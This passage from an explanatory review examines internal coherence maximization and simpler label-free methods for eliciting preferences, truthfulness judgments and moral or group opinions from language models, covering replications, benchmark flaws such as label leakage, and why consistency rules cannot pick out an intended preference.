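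However, any labels based on the model's own judgments would have this advantage, including its first guesses with the contradictions fixed. A better test of the score would compare ICM's labels with equally accurate labels that the same model produced in a simpler way.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the search depends on its initial labels. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama on TruthfulQA, they started some searches with correct labels, some with random ones and some with only wrong ones. Random labels did about as well on average as correct ones, with slightly more variation, and wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately. They didn't repeat the test on Alpaca, where recovering from bad initial labels might be harder if the model's concept of "more helpful" is weaker than its concept of "true".

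### Keeping the parts and dropping the score

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues ran the missing experiment by testing simple methods built from the other parts of ICM, without the score, on the same datasets with similar settings. Fabien Roger co-wrote both this paper and the original.

Their simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels half of them True and half False at random. Another enforces consistency by marking whichever of two opposite claims the model finds more believable as True and the other as False. The third method is bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples:

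1. Have the model label a random batch of claims without any examples.
2. Put eight of these claims in the prompt with their predicted labels, half of them True and half False, and have the model label a new batch.
3. Use up to 128 of the new labels as examples for the final judgments.

For fine-tuning, the model labels 512 examples and trains on them, then the updated model labels the next 512. This continues for three passes through the training set.

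Shrivastava and colleagues took the gap between the untrained model's score without examples and the same model's score with gold labels (the benchmark's own reference labels), and measured how much of it each method closed. If the model scores 50% without examples and 70% with gold labels, a method that scores 65% closes 75% of the gap. The table gives the range of these percentages across Alpaca, TruthfulQA and the mathematics solutions.

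| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

So random labels alone closed more than half of the gap, and bootstrapping with consistency closed nearly all of it. Further rounds of bootstrapping added at most one or two points to the prompting results. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried using only the most confident predictions as examples, to test whether ICM works by labelling easy cases first. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

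On Alpaca, consistency alone was almost enough. Fine-tuning on the model's unaided guesses, after removing the contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels. The unaided model may label two opposite claims True, which expresses no preference, but the consistency rule still picks the one to which the model gives the higher probability. A model can therefore score close to chance on Alpaca even though its probabilities contain useful information about which reply people prefer.

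The repeated relabelling during training also mattered. When Shrivastava and colleagues generated these labels once and left them fixed, fine-tuning did significantly worse.

Mutual predictability may still matter. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, a bootstrapped label depends on the labels already in the prompt, so bootstrapping tends to produce labels that predict one another even though it doesn't optimize for this. But their results do suggest that, on these datasets, you can get most of the benefit without computing ICM's score or running its compute-intensive search.

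In the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues used the fine-tuning variant to train the assistant. This variant is close to bootstrapping with consistency, except that each copy of the model relabels only claims it hasn't trained on. So the assistant's tie with its human-supervised counterpart is better evidence for this simpler family of methods than for the original search.

### Alpaca as a test of preference elicitation

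With a single randomly labelled example, Llama came within one point of its accuracy with gold-labelled examples on Alpaca. The random label was wrong about half the time, so the example contained almost no information about what people prefer. It must have helped mainly by showing the model the task and the form of the answer.

On mathematics, by contrast, the model reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with 16 gold-labeled examples. Bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to make much difference there, whereas on Alpaca it had little left to improve.

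This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that ICM's labels beat randomly corrupted ones. The number of examples may explain the difference. Shrivastava and colleagues used very few random examples, but Wen and colleagues filled the prompt with them, about 160 for Alpaca. One wrong label gives the model little information, but dozens suggest that the labels don't follow any standard it has learned.

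Matching gold labels on Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a preference, because a method can match them just by getting the base model to apply its default sense of "more helpful and harmless". The match does show that this default already agrees with people about as well as training on a couple of thousand of their votes could make it. Testing on Alpaca can reveal that a method fails, as it did for contrast-consistent search, but it can't distinguish well between methods that succeed.

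A harder test would use a standard that the model understands but wouldn't apply unprompted, such as some readers' preference for short answers. The poems about the sun are too hard a test, because nothing in the task connects "better" with the sun. Canavan and colleagues warn that standard preference datasets would probably make label-free methods look better than they are, and that failures could go unnoticed in real use because nobody would have the right answers.

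On Alpaca, the most confident quarter of the model's unaided guesses was only slightly more accurate than its average guess, so a developer who kept only those guesses as labels would gain little agreement with human raters. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter was significantly more accurate than average.

The test with blog posts was also easier than it had seemed. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% for the unaided model, against 80% for both ICM and gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the unaided model and 78% with gold labels. They aren't sure why their figures differ from the earlier ones, though the prompt format may have contributed. The model still does better than people at this task, but on their figures it needs hardly any elicitation. Random examples made it significantly worse, and one round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold labels.

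Commenting on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, a reader worried that researchers would respond to harder benchmarks with the smallest fix that passed them. The reply was that a fix could still be valuable if it solved 90% of the problem across many realistic stress tests, including new ones built by others, without exploiting differences between the tests and real use.

### A stray space and a leaky rule

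Part of the original gap came from a small mistake in the prompts. In the code Wen and colleagues released, each prompt ended with a space. Llama's vocabulary usually stores a word together with the space before it, so text that ends in a space rarely continues with a word. For example, Llama continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end, it produced "1300KM from Spain". Likewise, its most probable continuations of the labelling prompts were mostly numbers instead of the "True" or "False" the task called for.

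Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with random examples. The space therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's poor accuracy without examples, but it hid some of the benefit of adding them. The comparison with ICM is also uneven, because Shrivastava and colleagues used corrected prompts for their simple methods but took ICM's results from the original paper. ICM might have scored higher with the same correction, but they had too much trouble running it to find out.

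TruthfulQA has a more serious problem, because its consistency rule uses the answer key. Wen and colleagues describe a rule that two different answers can't both be true. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice gives two answers to the same question the same label if their reference labels match, and opposite labels if they don't.

One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same reference label. A model might wrongly accept Saint Petersburg because it isn't a capital, but London obviously is one. Under the rule, recognizing that London is wrong settles all four labels. Labeling all four True would also tend to score badly in the search, because the answers contradict one another and the labels would be hard to predict.

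So leakage may have raised the scores of both ICM and the simple methods that enforce consistency. It probably isn't the main reason for ICM's success on TruthfulQA, since removing the rule made the results only moderately worse. Alpaca doesn't have this problem because its rule depends only on two claims reversing the order of the replies, which anyone can see without knowing how people voted.

### More gold labels, more accuracy

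The training sets in the original comparison had only about 2,000 examples, although Alpaca and the mathematics data have more than ten times as many with gold labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets to about 30,000 examples, models trained on gold labels gained about ten points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse but didn't make the larger set more useful.

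Shrivastava and colleagues think small training runs mostly bring out what a model can already do, while larger ones teach it something new. If so, label-free methods matched gold labels partly because there were too few gold labels to teach the model much. The results for Claude 4 Sonnet's reward models fit this explanation, since training on 5,000 human labels beat ICM.

For mathematics, the ten points presumably reflect the model getting better at recognizing correct solutions. For Alpaca, the model may have become better at judging replies, or better at predicting what this kind of rater likes, including any preference for long answers. The test can't distinguish these two possibilities, because its reference answers are also raters' votes.

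Nobody seems to have tested ICM itself at this scale. Labelling 30,000 claims in a single search would take at least 450 million forward passes, by the earlier n²/2 estimate.

### Running the official code

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM's results with the code that Wen and colleagues released. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65%, then slowly dropped to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that they had used the same settings for their published results. Other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues.

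An accuracy of 46% is close to chance, so a reward model trained on the final Alpaca labels would have learned little or nothing about what people prefer. Reversing every label in a set that is 75% accurate would give 25%, so the search hadn't simply swapped "better" and "worse".

The cause is unknown. ICM's score allows wrong labels to support one another, so errors could spread as the set grows. The published description and pseudocode also differ on when the search may repair a contradiction, so implementations may differ too. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

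In ordinary supervised training, an engineer could rescue such a run by early stopping, which means regularly checking accuracy on labelled examples and keeping the version from just before the decline. But this requires the labels that ICM is supposed to do without. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore considered it unfair to report peak accuracy, particularly since the period of high accuracy could be short. Reporting the highest point on a fluctuating curve would also overstate how well the method works.

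A developer might instead watch how predictable the labels are on average, which needs no answer key. This would help only if predictability fell along with accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues plotted only accuracy, so their runs don't show whether predictability would have given any warning.

A few dozen human verdicts might catch a collapse on Alpaca, though using them would make the method slightly supervised. With an idealized preference, a developer would have no verdicts to check against. They could still see if every claim had received the same label, but not if the search had drifted from helpfulness to another standard, such as length.

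### The original authors' checks and other attempts

Wen and colleagues write that they were very sceptical of their results at first, because the accuracy was suspiciously close to that of training on the real labels. They reran the experiment several times on different datasets. They also ran the algorithm on a new file that contained the data without the labels. Finally, one of them independently repeated the work in another codebase, with the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reached the same findings.

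These checks make it unlikely that the results came from accidentally training on the labels or from a bug in one program. They don't settle the problem with the released code. The coauthor's replication used a different model as well as different code, and Wen and colleagues give no separate figures for it. Deleting the labels also wouldn't remove the leak in TruthfulQA if the file still recorded which answers had to share a label.

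The 2026 version of the paper doesn't discuss the failed reproduction. As of October 2026, Wen and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply or a correction to the code.

Other groups have applied ICM to other tasks, which doesn't show that its results on Alpaca replicate. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to three moral benchmarks. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025) describes a separate implementation for mathematics. Its developer had a model write eight solutions to each problem, labelled them with ICM, and trained small models to prefer the solutions labelled True. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 63.2% to 66.0% on 500 problems, a gain of 14 problems. The write-up doesn't report how many of the labels were correct, so the gain is weak evidence that the search itself worked.

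Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their later stress tests because they judged that it produced about equally accurate labels with far less compute. They based this judgment on the study by Shrivastava and colleagues, who compared bootstrapping with ICM's published scores because they couldn't get stable ICM scores themselves.

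## Whose moral and political judgments come out?

Two studies from 2026 applied internal coherence maximization (ICM), the search for labels that predict one another, to claims that require taking sides on morals or politics. Judging whether a reply is helpful rarely requires this. Alizadeh and colleagues had models label moral claims without specifying whose morality to apply. Mahbub and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, named a group in every task, such as Brazilians or Republicans, and tested how well the labels helped a model represent that group.

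### Everyday morality

Alizadeh and colleagues used four base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. Their first benchmark was the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) had used it to train Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* A typical claim is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model must label true or false. Because ICM takes so much compute, Alizadeh and colleagues drew a random sample of 2,024 items.

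ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. Without examples, the smaller Llama did barely better than chance and the larger one got about 75% right. The chat versions of both Llamas did about eight points better than the base versions. Adding many human-labelled examples to the chat versions' prompts helped only slightly, so they still did worse than ICM.

Jiang and colleagues had concluded from the same collection that developers must teach models morality explicitly, because GPT-3, a base model from 2020, got 60.2% of the judgments right and Delphi got 92.8%. But ICM's results suggest that newer base models have already learned much of what the Norm Bank teaches. The difference between 81% and 92.8% is only a rough guide to what explicit teaching would add, since the two studies used different samples.

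"Accurate" here means agreeing with the annotators. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi's judgments descriptive, meaning they predict what people think about a situation and don't establish what is right.

Alizadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the labels. ICM's labels gave slightly better results than human labels for three of the four models. However, they describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, while ICM's labels were used to fine-tune a base model, so the source of the labels wasn't the only difference.

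The preprint from January 2026 includes an experiment that the conference version omits. Alizadeh and colleagues labelled 4,000 Norm Bank items with ICM, trained a reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of about 199,000 items. A second reward model trained on all of these labels got between 71.3% and 75.4% right, close to one trained on human labels. They trained two assistants for 10,000 episodes each, and the one trained without human labels won 71.7% of the comparisons. They don't say who or what judged these comparisons, so it is hard to know what the assistant was better at.

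### Duties, fairness and pleasantness

The second benchmark, ETHICS, comes from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Alizadeh and colleagues used four of its five parts and sampled 1,024 items from each. Each commonsense item describes something the narrator did, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, and the model judges whether it was clearly wrong. The deontology part covers questions of duty, such as whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable. The justice part covers reasons for treating people differently and claims about what someone deserves. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

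| Part of ETHICS | Base model without examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology and justice | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% | 60% |

The other models show a similar pattern. Mistral rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarianism. The larger Llama rose from 76% to 82% on utilitarianism and reached about 94% on deontology and justice.

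The utilitarian part matters most here because it is the only one that compares two options, as preference data does. The task hardly requires weighing consequences for several people, which is the difficulty Alizadeh and colleagues use to explain the low scores. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers write two scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they were for the person in them, from the perspective of a typical American. In one pair, the narrator eats something because it looks tasty and finds that it is sour. It is an apple in one scenario and a laundry detergent capsule in the other.

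The wording may be a better explanation. In the example Alizadeh and colleagues print, the prompt contains a question about which statement is "more useful", followed by a claim that statement A is "more pleasant" than statement B. Both statements describe playing hide and seek with a younger brother. In one he giggles whenever the narrator catches him, and in the other he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Someone could reasonably find the giggling more pleasant and the nap more useful.

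Noise in the reference labels probably isn't the main reason. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues trained much smaller models on labelled examples, and the best got 81.9% of the ordinary test pairs right, but only 67.4% on a harder test set from which they had filtered out easy cues. Alizadeh and colleagues don't say which set they sampled. If it was the ordinary one, the smaller Llama did much worse than a model trained on labels can do.

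The role of the consistency rule in these experiments is also unclear. Alizadeh and colleagues don't state a rule for each task and give only the general example that "A better than B" and "B better than A" can't both be true. That rule could apply to the utilitarian pairs if the data contained each pair in both orders, but it has no obvious use for a single claim about expired meat. The Norm Bank contains logically paired statements, but a random sample of 2,024 would include both halves of very few pairs.

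If no rule applied, the labels came from mutual predictability alone. On Alpaca, removing the rule usually made the search give every claim the same label. That can't have happened on most of ETHICS. Workers wrote equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable examples for the short commonsense cases and the justice claims, so a single label would have scored about 50% on these. The results are therefore some evidence that mutual predictability alone can sort moral claims, at least where the model has a clear concept of "wrong".

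### Agreement by selection

ETHICS can't show whose morality a model applies where people disagree, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out the examples people disagreed about. They had several workers relabel each example and discarded the examples with low agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They took the longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. These choices make sense for measuring whether a model knows widely shared norms, but they also mean that a model with almost any ordinary moral outlook would score well.

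Some cultural difference remains. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and annotators from India matched their labels on 93.9% of the commonsense cases. Mistral with ICM matched 96%, though the two figures come from different samples and may not be strictly comparable. Still, a base model with no human labels seems to agree with the North American and British annotators about as closely as the Indian annotators do.

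The scores may be this high because the models' pretraining data included the cases and their answers. Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS dataset on the web in 2020, years before the release of the models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested. The Norm Bank doesn't provide independent confirmation, because it takes some of its material from the commonsense part of ETHICS. Alizadeh and colleagues don't report a check for contamination. The simplest check would be to write new cases after the models' training cutoff and see whether ICM does as well on them.

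Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 stories on which Reddit users were split, but Alizadeh and colleagues didn't use them. Accuracy would mean little on these stories, but the labels could show which side a model takes and whether models trained on different text take the same side.

### When "true" is usually the right answer

The third test measures bias between groups. Alizadeh and colleagues adapted it from the Delphi experiment's benchmark, which combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as "poor people", "Muslims" and "people from Norway", to produce 8,094 statements. Each has a current-world form ("women have the right to equal pay") and an ideal-world form ("women should have the right to equal pay"). On average, base models got 11.97% wrong and chat models 9.85%, while 4.1% of ICM's labels were wrong.

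A search that labelled every statement true would also do well on this test. All 38 ideal-world statements are true, including negative ones such as "should not be held in slavery or servitude", so it would make no errors on them. In the current-world form, seven of the 38 are reversed, as in "are held in slavery or servitude", and the expected answer for these is presumably "false". The search would therefore be wrong on 18.4% of current-world statements, or 9.2% of the statements in both forms together.

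ICM's 4.1% is better than either figure, so its labels had not simply collapsed into a single answer. If the averages for the base and chat models cover both forms, which Alizadeh and colleagues don't make clear, those models did slightly worse than a rule of always answering "true".

The ideal-world results are much weaker evidence. All the models made fewer errors on these statements, and Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias, but a tendency to answer "true" would have the same effect. Reversing some of the statements, for example to "should be held in slavery", would separate the two explanations.

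Some of the current-world answers are also factually doubtful. Almost a third of the statements are about people from particular countries, including North Korea, Afghanistan and Myanmar. One statement is that the group "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". A model that labels this true of people from North Korea may be reflecting its training text about their government, but the test would count the answer as bias. The statement that a group "have the right to leave any country" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a moral right or a legal one.

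Mutual predictability probably helps with this test because it makes the search favour giving every group the same answer, which has little to do with moral insight. When a prompt contains "women have the right to own property: True" and the same for several other groups, "True" is the easiest prediction for the next group. Uniform answers are what anyone would want for human rights, but the same pressure could erase real differences between groups when the question is what those groups believe.

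ICM's improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. People on the web disagree openly about rights in these areas, so the model might have a less settled pattern to extend.

### Naming the group

Mahbub and colleagues have the base model judge claims about how a particular group would answer a question. Each group is described by a short persona, such as a nationality, a political affiliation or a style of reading. For a survey question on whether women should have equal rights with men, the claim for Brazil is "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". The model labels it true or false, and ICM searches for labels that predict one another across all the claims about Brazil. ICM runs separately for each group, so it never uses labels about Brazilians as evidence about Germans.

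This wording changes the task to explicitly predicting people's opinions, which is only one of the things a verdict could reflect. A claim about what most Brazilians would answer is factual, and a survey can settle it. The model can judge it without having any view on whether women should have equal rights.

The procedure for the surveys has four steps:

1. Divide the questions into four parts, and set one part aside for testing.
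2. Use ICM and the base model to label the claims in the other three parts for one group.
3. Put a description of the group and the labelled claims into a prompt for the chat version of the same model.
4. Have the chat model answer the questions in the part set aside, then repeat with each of the other parts.

The base model does the labelling because Mahbub and colleagues expect it to have kept more of the range of opinion in its pretraining text. The chat model gives the answers because it follows instructions better. One search takes four to six hours, and thirteen countries with four parts each need 52 searches.

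Mahbub and colleagues describe their search only in terms of predictability. But they limited the questions to those with two or three possible answers, so that each answer would have a clear logical relation to the others. Pei's (2026) thesis on the same project, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, also describes labelling "logically related claims". The logical rule was presumably that a majority can't give two different answers to one question.

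The experiments used two collections of survey questions, GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA, along with a writing task and comparisons between replies. They compared examples labelled by ICM with the same examples carrying gold labels, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Benchmark | Groups | Chat model's task | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | Predict the most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
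| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | Predict the most common survey answer | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Four styles of reader | Choose the preferred reply | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | Three US political groups | Write an answer, scored from 0 to 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Without examples, the chat model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. Examples improved these scores considerably, and it made little difference whether people had labelled them.

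Persona-Tailoring is closest to the necklace question. One of its four reader styles is "Direct, Concise, Fact-first", and a reader with that style would presumably prefer the 53-word reply. Another is "Dialogic, Scholarly, Nuanced". Mahbub and colleagues formed these styles by sorting written descriptions of readers by keywords, so they don't correspond to groups that anyone surveyed. ICM's examples raised accuracy from 67% to 74% for the concise reader and from 66% to 70% for the scholarly one. This suggests that ICM can work with a standard other than the model's default if that standard is stated in the prompt, but it doesn't show that ICM could discover that a reader likes short answers.

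For the scholarly reader, only 58% of ICM's own labels were correct. Examples with these labels still improved the chat model's choices, so it is unclear what the examples contribute.

### Equally accurate but less coherent

To find out, Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of labels for the same examples. They changed ICM's labels at random until the new set was less coherent but had the same accuracy to within half a percentage point. They call this condition accuracy-matched and average its results over five random versions.

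Suppose ICM labels 100 claims about Germany and gets 80 right. If we correct ten of its mistakes and introduce ten new ones at random, the accuracy stays at 80%. But the new labels are harder to predict from one another, because some of the new mistakes contradict what the other labels imply about Germans.

The chat model did worse with the accuracy-matched labels than with ICM's labels on all four benchmarks. Across six models and the same four benchmarks, this was true in 23 of 24 cases. Mahbub and colleagues report a loss of roughly eight points on each of the two surveys and conclude that the coherence of the examples matters more than their accuracy.

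For GlobalOpinionQA, Mahbub and colleagues' own detailed results show a smaller loss. The accuracy-matched labels averaged 67.0% over the four parts of the data, 4.7 points below ICM's labels, and the two sets tied on one part. Correct labels seem to help somewhat even in an incoherent set, since 67.0% is about three points above the level without examples and more than five above the 61.4% that the chat model scored with what appear to be random labels. This conflicts with their claim that accurate but incoherent labels carry essentially no usable signal, which they base on results falling back to the level without examples.

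The control also doesn't separate coherence from the kind of mistake the labels contain. ICM's mistakes fall mostly where the model is wrong about a group, while random changes also put mistakes on easy claims, such as a label saying that most Democrats think women shouldn't have equal rights. Such a label is bound to lower coherence, because coherence is measured by how predictable the labels are to the model. It could also do harm in a simpler way, by making the chat model less likely to treat the labels as describing Democrats at all. Wen and colleagues had found the same advantage over randomly corrupted labels on other tasks, with the same ambiguity.

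Another country's survey answers would make a better control. If the most common answers in France and Germany agreed on 80% of the questions, the French answers could serve as labels for Germany with 80% accuracy. The errors would be consistent with one another because they would reflect French views. If these labels worked as well as ICM's, coherent labels would help even when they reflected another group's views. If they worked worse, ICM's advantage would depend on matching what the model already believes about Germans.

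Either way, a developer can't judge a set of examples by counting correct labels, because the chat model in the experiment was sensitive to which labels were wrong.

The tie in accuracy between ICM's labels and gold labels is also compatible with both prompts leaving the model wrong about what is distinctive of a group. The labelling model and the answering model share their pretraining, so they probably make many of the same errors about a country, and ICM's examples won't correct them. The gold labels do contain surprising true answers, but a surprising answer to one question may not help much with the next.

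### Groups that gained little

The effect of ICM's examples varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. The examples raised accuracy substantially for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. In the US survey, they raised accuracy for Democrats and Republicans but not significantly for Independents.

ICM's labels were about 90% accurate for the two parties and 76% for Independents. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, since plenty of American text discusses Independents. The gap fits the idea that the method needs a group whose answers predict one another. Party members' views tend to go together, so if you know what most Republicans think about gun laws, you can guess what they think about taxes. But "Independent" covers people who lean left, lean right or don't follow politics.

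On OvertonBench, the chat model wrote answers to politically sensitive questions, and another language model scored how well each answer represented the group. The second model's scores have a 0.88 correlation with human ratings. The table shows how the results varied by group.

| Group | No examples | ICM examples |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4.75 | 4.80 |
| Independents | 3.82 | 4.18 |
| Republicans | 2.80 | 3.88 |

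The first column suggests whose views the chat model expresses most easily. Without examples, it wrote well as a Democrat but much worse as a Republican, even though the prompt named the group. Adding the examples closed about half of that gap. Oddly, only 62.5% of ICM's labels for Republicans were correct, the lowest of the three groups. The examples may have captured the general tone of Republican answers while getting particular positions wrong, and the score might reward tone.

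The method's success also depends on the model. OLMo 3 7B did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four benchmarks. Mahbub and colleagues think the model lacked enough knowledge of group values. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest Llama fully matched its performance with gold labels. The others recovered about half to two-thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave. On Persona-Tailoring, by contrast, the smaller model in each of the three families benefited more than the larger one. A developer would have to check each combination of model and group, which requires some survey answers.

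### Four answers from a survey

Mahbub and colleagues propose asking people about the questions on which ICM is least certain. After a first search, they find the label with the lowest probability given all the others, replace it with the correct answer, and run the search again with that answer fixed. They did this once for each of the four parts of the data, so each country needed four human labels.

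They tried it on the three countries with the lowest accuracy. For comparison, they also chose questions at random and by active learning, which here means choosing the questions the chat model was least confident about. The table shows accuracy on the test questions after adding the labels.

| How the questions were chosen | Nigeria | Indonesia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM's least certain labels | 70% | 61% | 76% |
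| Active learning | 37% | 54% | 72% |
| At random | 42% | 54% | 61% |

Accuracy for Nigeria rose 33 points, so it must have started at about 37%. Mahbub and colleagues call this starting point "roughly even", but it is well below the 50% expected from guessing on questions with two answers. Choosing labels by active learning left Nigeria's accuracy at about the same level, so it mattered which questions got human answers.

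One fixed answer per search made a surprisingly large difference. ICM's score lets wrong labels reinforce each other, so the first search may have settled on a bad set of labels that the fixed answer then made hard to maintain. But these tests used a single random seed, whereas the main procedure repeats the search from several seeds and keeps the best result, so an unlucky first search could account for some of Nigeria's low start. Running the search again with several seeds and no new answers would show how much.

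Mahbub and colleagues present targeted labels as a remedy for groups poorly represented in pretraining data. Nigeria and Indonesia may fit that description, but Britain doesn't, given how much English text comes from there, so something else must have caused its low accuracy. The labels helped in these three countries, where the first search had done badly, but produced no statistically significant change in the other ten. Since the experimenters chose the three countries for their low scores, some of the improvement might have come from chance.

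The "human" labels in this experiment were the most common Nigerian answers in the existing survey, not new answers collected from Nigerians. A real user supplying labels would be one person, and if 55% of Nigerians favour an answer, a randomly chosen Nigerian will give a different one 45% of the time. The search would then treat that minority view as a fixed fact about the country. To get labels as good as the experiment's, a developer would need to ask many people each question, though the survey would still be short, with only four questions.

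### Is a coherent profile a faithful one?

Mahbub and colleagues base their method on the idea that a group's position on one issue constrains its likely position on related issues. They connect this to reflective equilibrium, a kind of agreement among judgments that a single person can aim for. But a country's survey answers come from many people who never tried to reconcile their views with one another.

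Majority answers can contradict each other even when every person's answers are consistent. Suppose a country has three factions of equal size, and everyone accepts that more public spending requires higher taxes or more borrowing.

| | Spend more? | Raise taxes? | Borrow more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faction 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faction 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

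Each faction has a workable view, but the majority wants more spending and rejects both ways of paying for it. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The last row gives the correct labels for "what the majority would answer". A search for consistent labels might change one of them, and the result would then match one faction's views or no one's.

ICM won't necessarily make this mistake. It measures coherence by how well the model can predict the labels, and a model trained on many opinion polls may have learned that voters often want more spending without higher taxes. The incoherent row would then be easier to predict. The danger is greatest for groups described in the training text mainly by outsiders, who tend to portray a group as more uniform than it is. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining text is only a proxy for people's values and may misrepresent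 majority opinion in regions with little internet presence.

The experiment with targeted labels gives some direct evidence that coherence and accuracy can diverge. When the experimenters fixed the targeted labels to the correct answers for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, accuracy rose but coherence fell. The search had therefore found a profile for each country that was more coherent but less accurate than the corrected one. Across the three ways of choosing questions, though, the one that gave the highest accuracy also gave the highest coherence. So coherence is a useful sign of accuracy, but maximizing it can produce a profile that matches the group less well than a less coherent one would.

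Logical stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Mahbub and colleagues measured it by asking about two opposite answers separately and counting how often the model accepted exactly one. ICM's examples made the chat model more stable than gold labels did. But on GlobalOpinionQA, the base model without examples was also very stable despite its low accuracy, so a model can be consistently wrong about a country's opinions.

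The scoring does not show how divided a group is. An answer counts as correct if it is the most common one in the survey, whether 95% of people gave it or 45%. Mahbub and colleagues write that they also compare predicted and observed distributions of opinion, but the results they cite are accuracies against the most common answer. They also left out questions with five-point scales, where people can express a mild or neutral view.

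This matters when an assistant uses the profile to answer an individual. If 55% of Nigerians support a policy, the profile "Nigerians support it" is scored as fully correct, but the assistant would attribute that view to every Nigerian user, including the 45% who don't hold it.

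## Why does consistency not single out the intended preference?

A consistency rule can reject a set of labels that contradicts itself, but it gives no way to choose among the many sets that don't.

### Counting the consistent labellings

Suppose the only rule is that "A is better than B" excludes "B is better than A". One comparison then has two consistent labellings, one for each winner. A second comparison, about another prompt, doubles the number to four, because the rule does not connect verdicts about different prompts. In general, n separate comparisons have 2ⁿ consistent labellings. For the 2,048 Alpaca pairs that Wen and colleagues used for training, this number has 617 digits.

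When a prompt has several replies, developers can also require transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Four replies form six pairs, which can be labelled in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of these labellings are transitive, one for each ranking of the replies from best to worst.

| Replies to one prompt | Pairs | Labellings without contradictions | Also transitive |
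|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million |

With ten replies, only about one labelling in ten million is transitive, so checking for transitivity is a good way to catch careless or random judgments. But rankings by length, politeness, flattery or how often a reply uses the letter "e" are all transitive, and so are their reverses. Decision theory has further rules for choices between gambles, but people with opposite tastes can obey all of them. A rule that holds for every standard of comparison can't be used to choose between them. On Alpaca, each prompt has only two replies, so transitivity rules out no labellings.

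A few human verdicts can do more than any of these rules to identify the intended preference. If helpfulness and length favour different replies on 30% of pairs, ten randomly chosen pairs have a 97% chance of including at least one where the two standards differ. This assumes that the human verdicts are reliable and that the developer already suspects length. A developer with no particular standard in mind would have too many to rule out one by one.

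### A perfect probe for any feature

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss has the same weakness. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, there is a probe that outputs that feature and has zero loss.

To see why, let h be 1 for a question that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't. The feature might be that the answer is "yes", that Choice 1 is the longer reply, or that a coin came up heads when someone tossed it for that question. Now define a probe that gives probability h to the "yes" text of each pair and 1 − h to the "no" text. The two terms of the loss become:

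consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's prediction is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which equals h, so its answers match the feature on every question. A real probe's S-shaped curve never reaches 0 or 1, but it can get very close.

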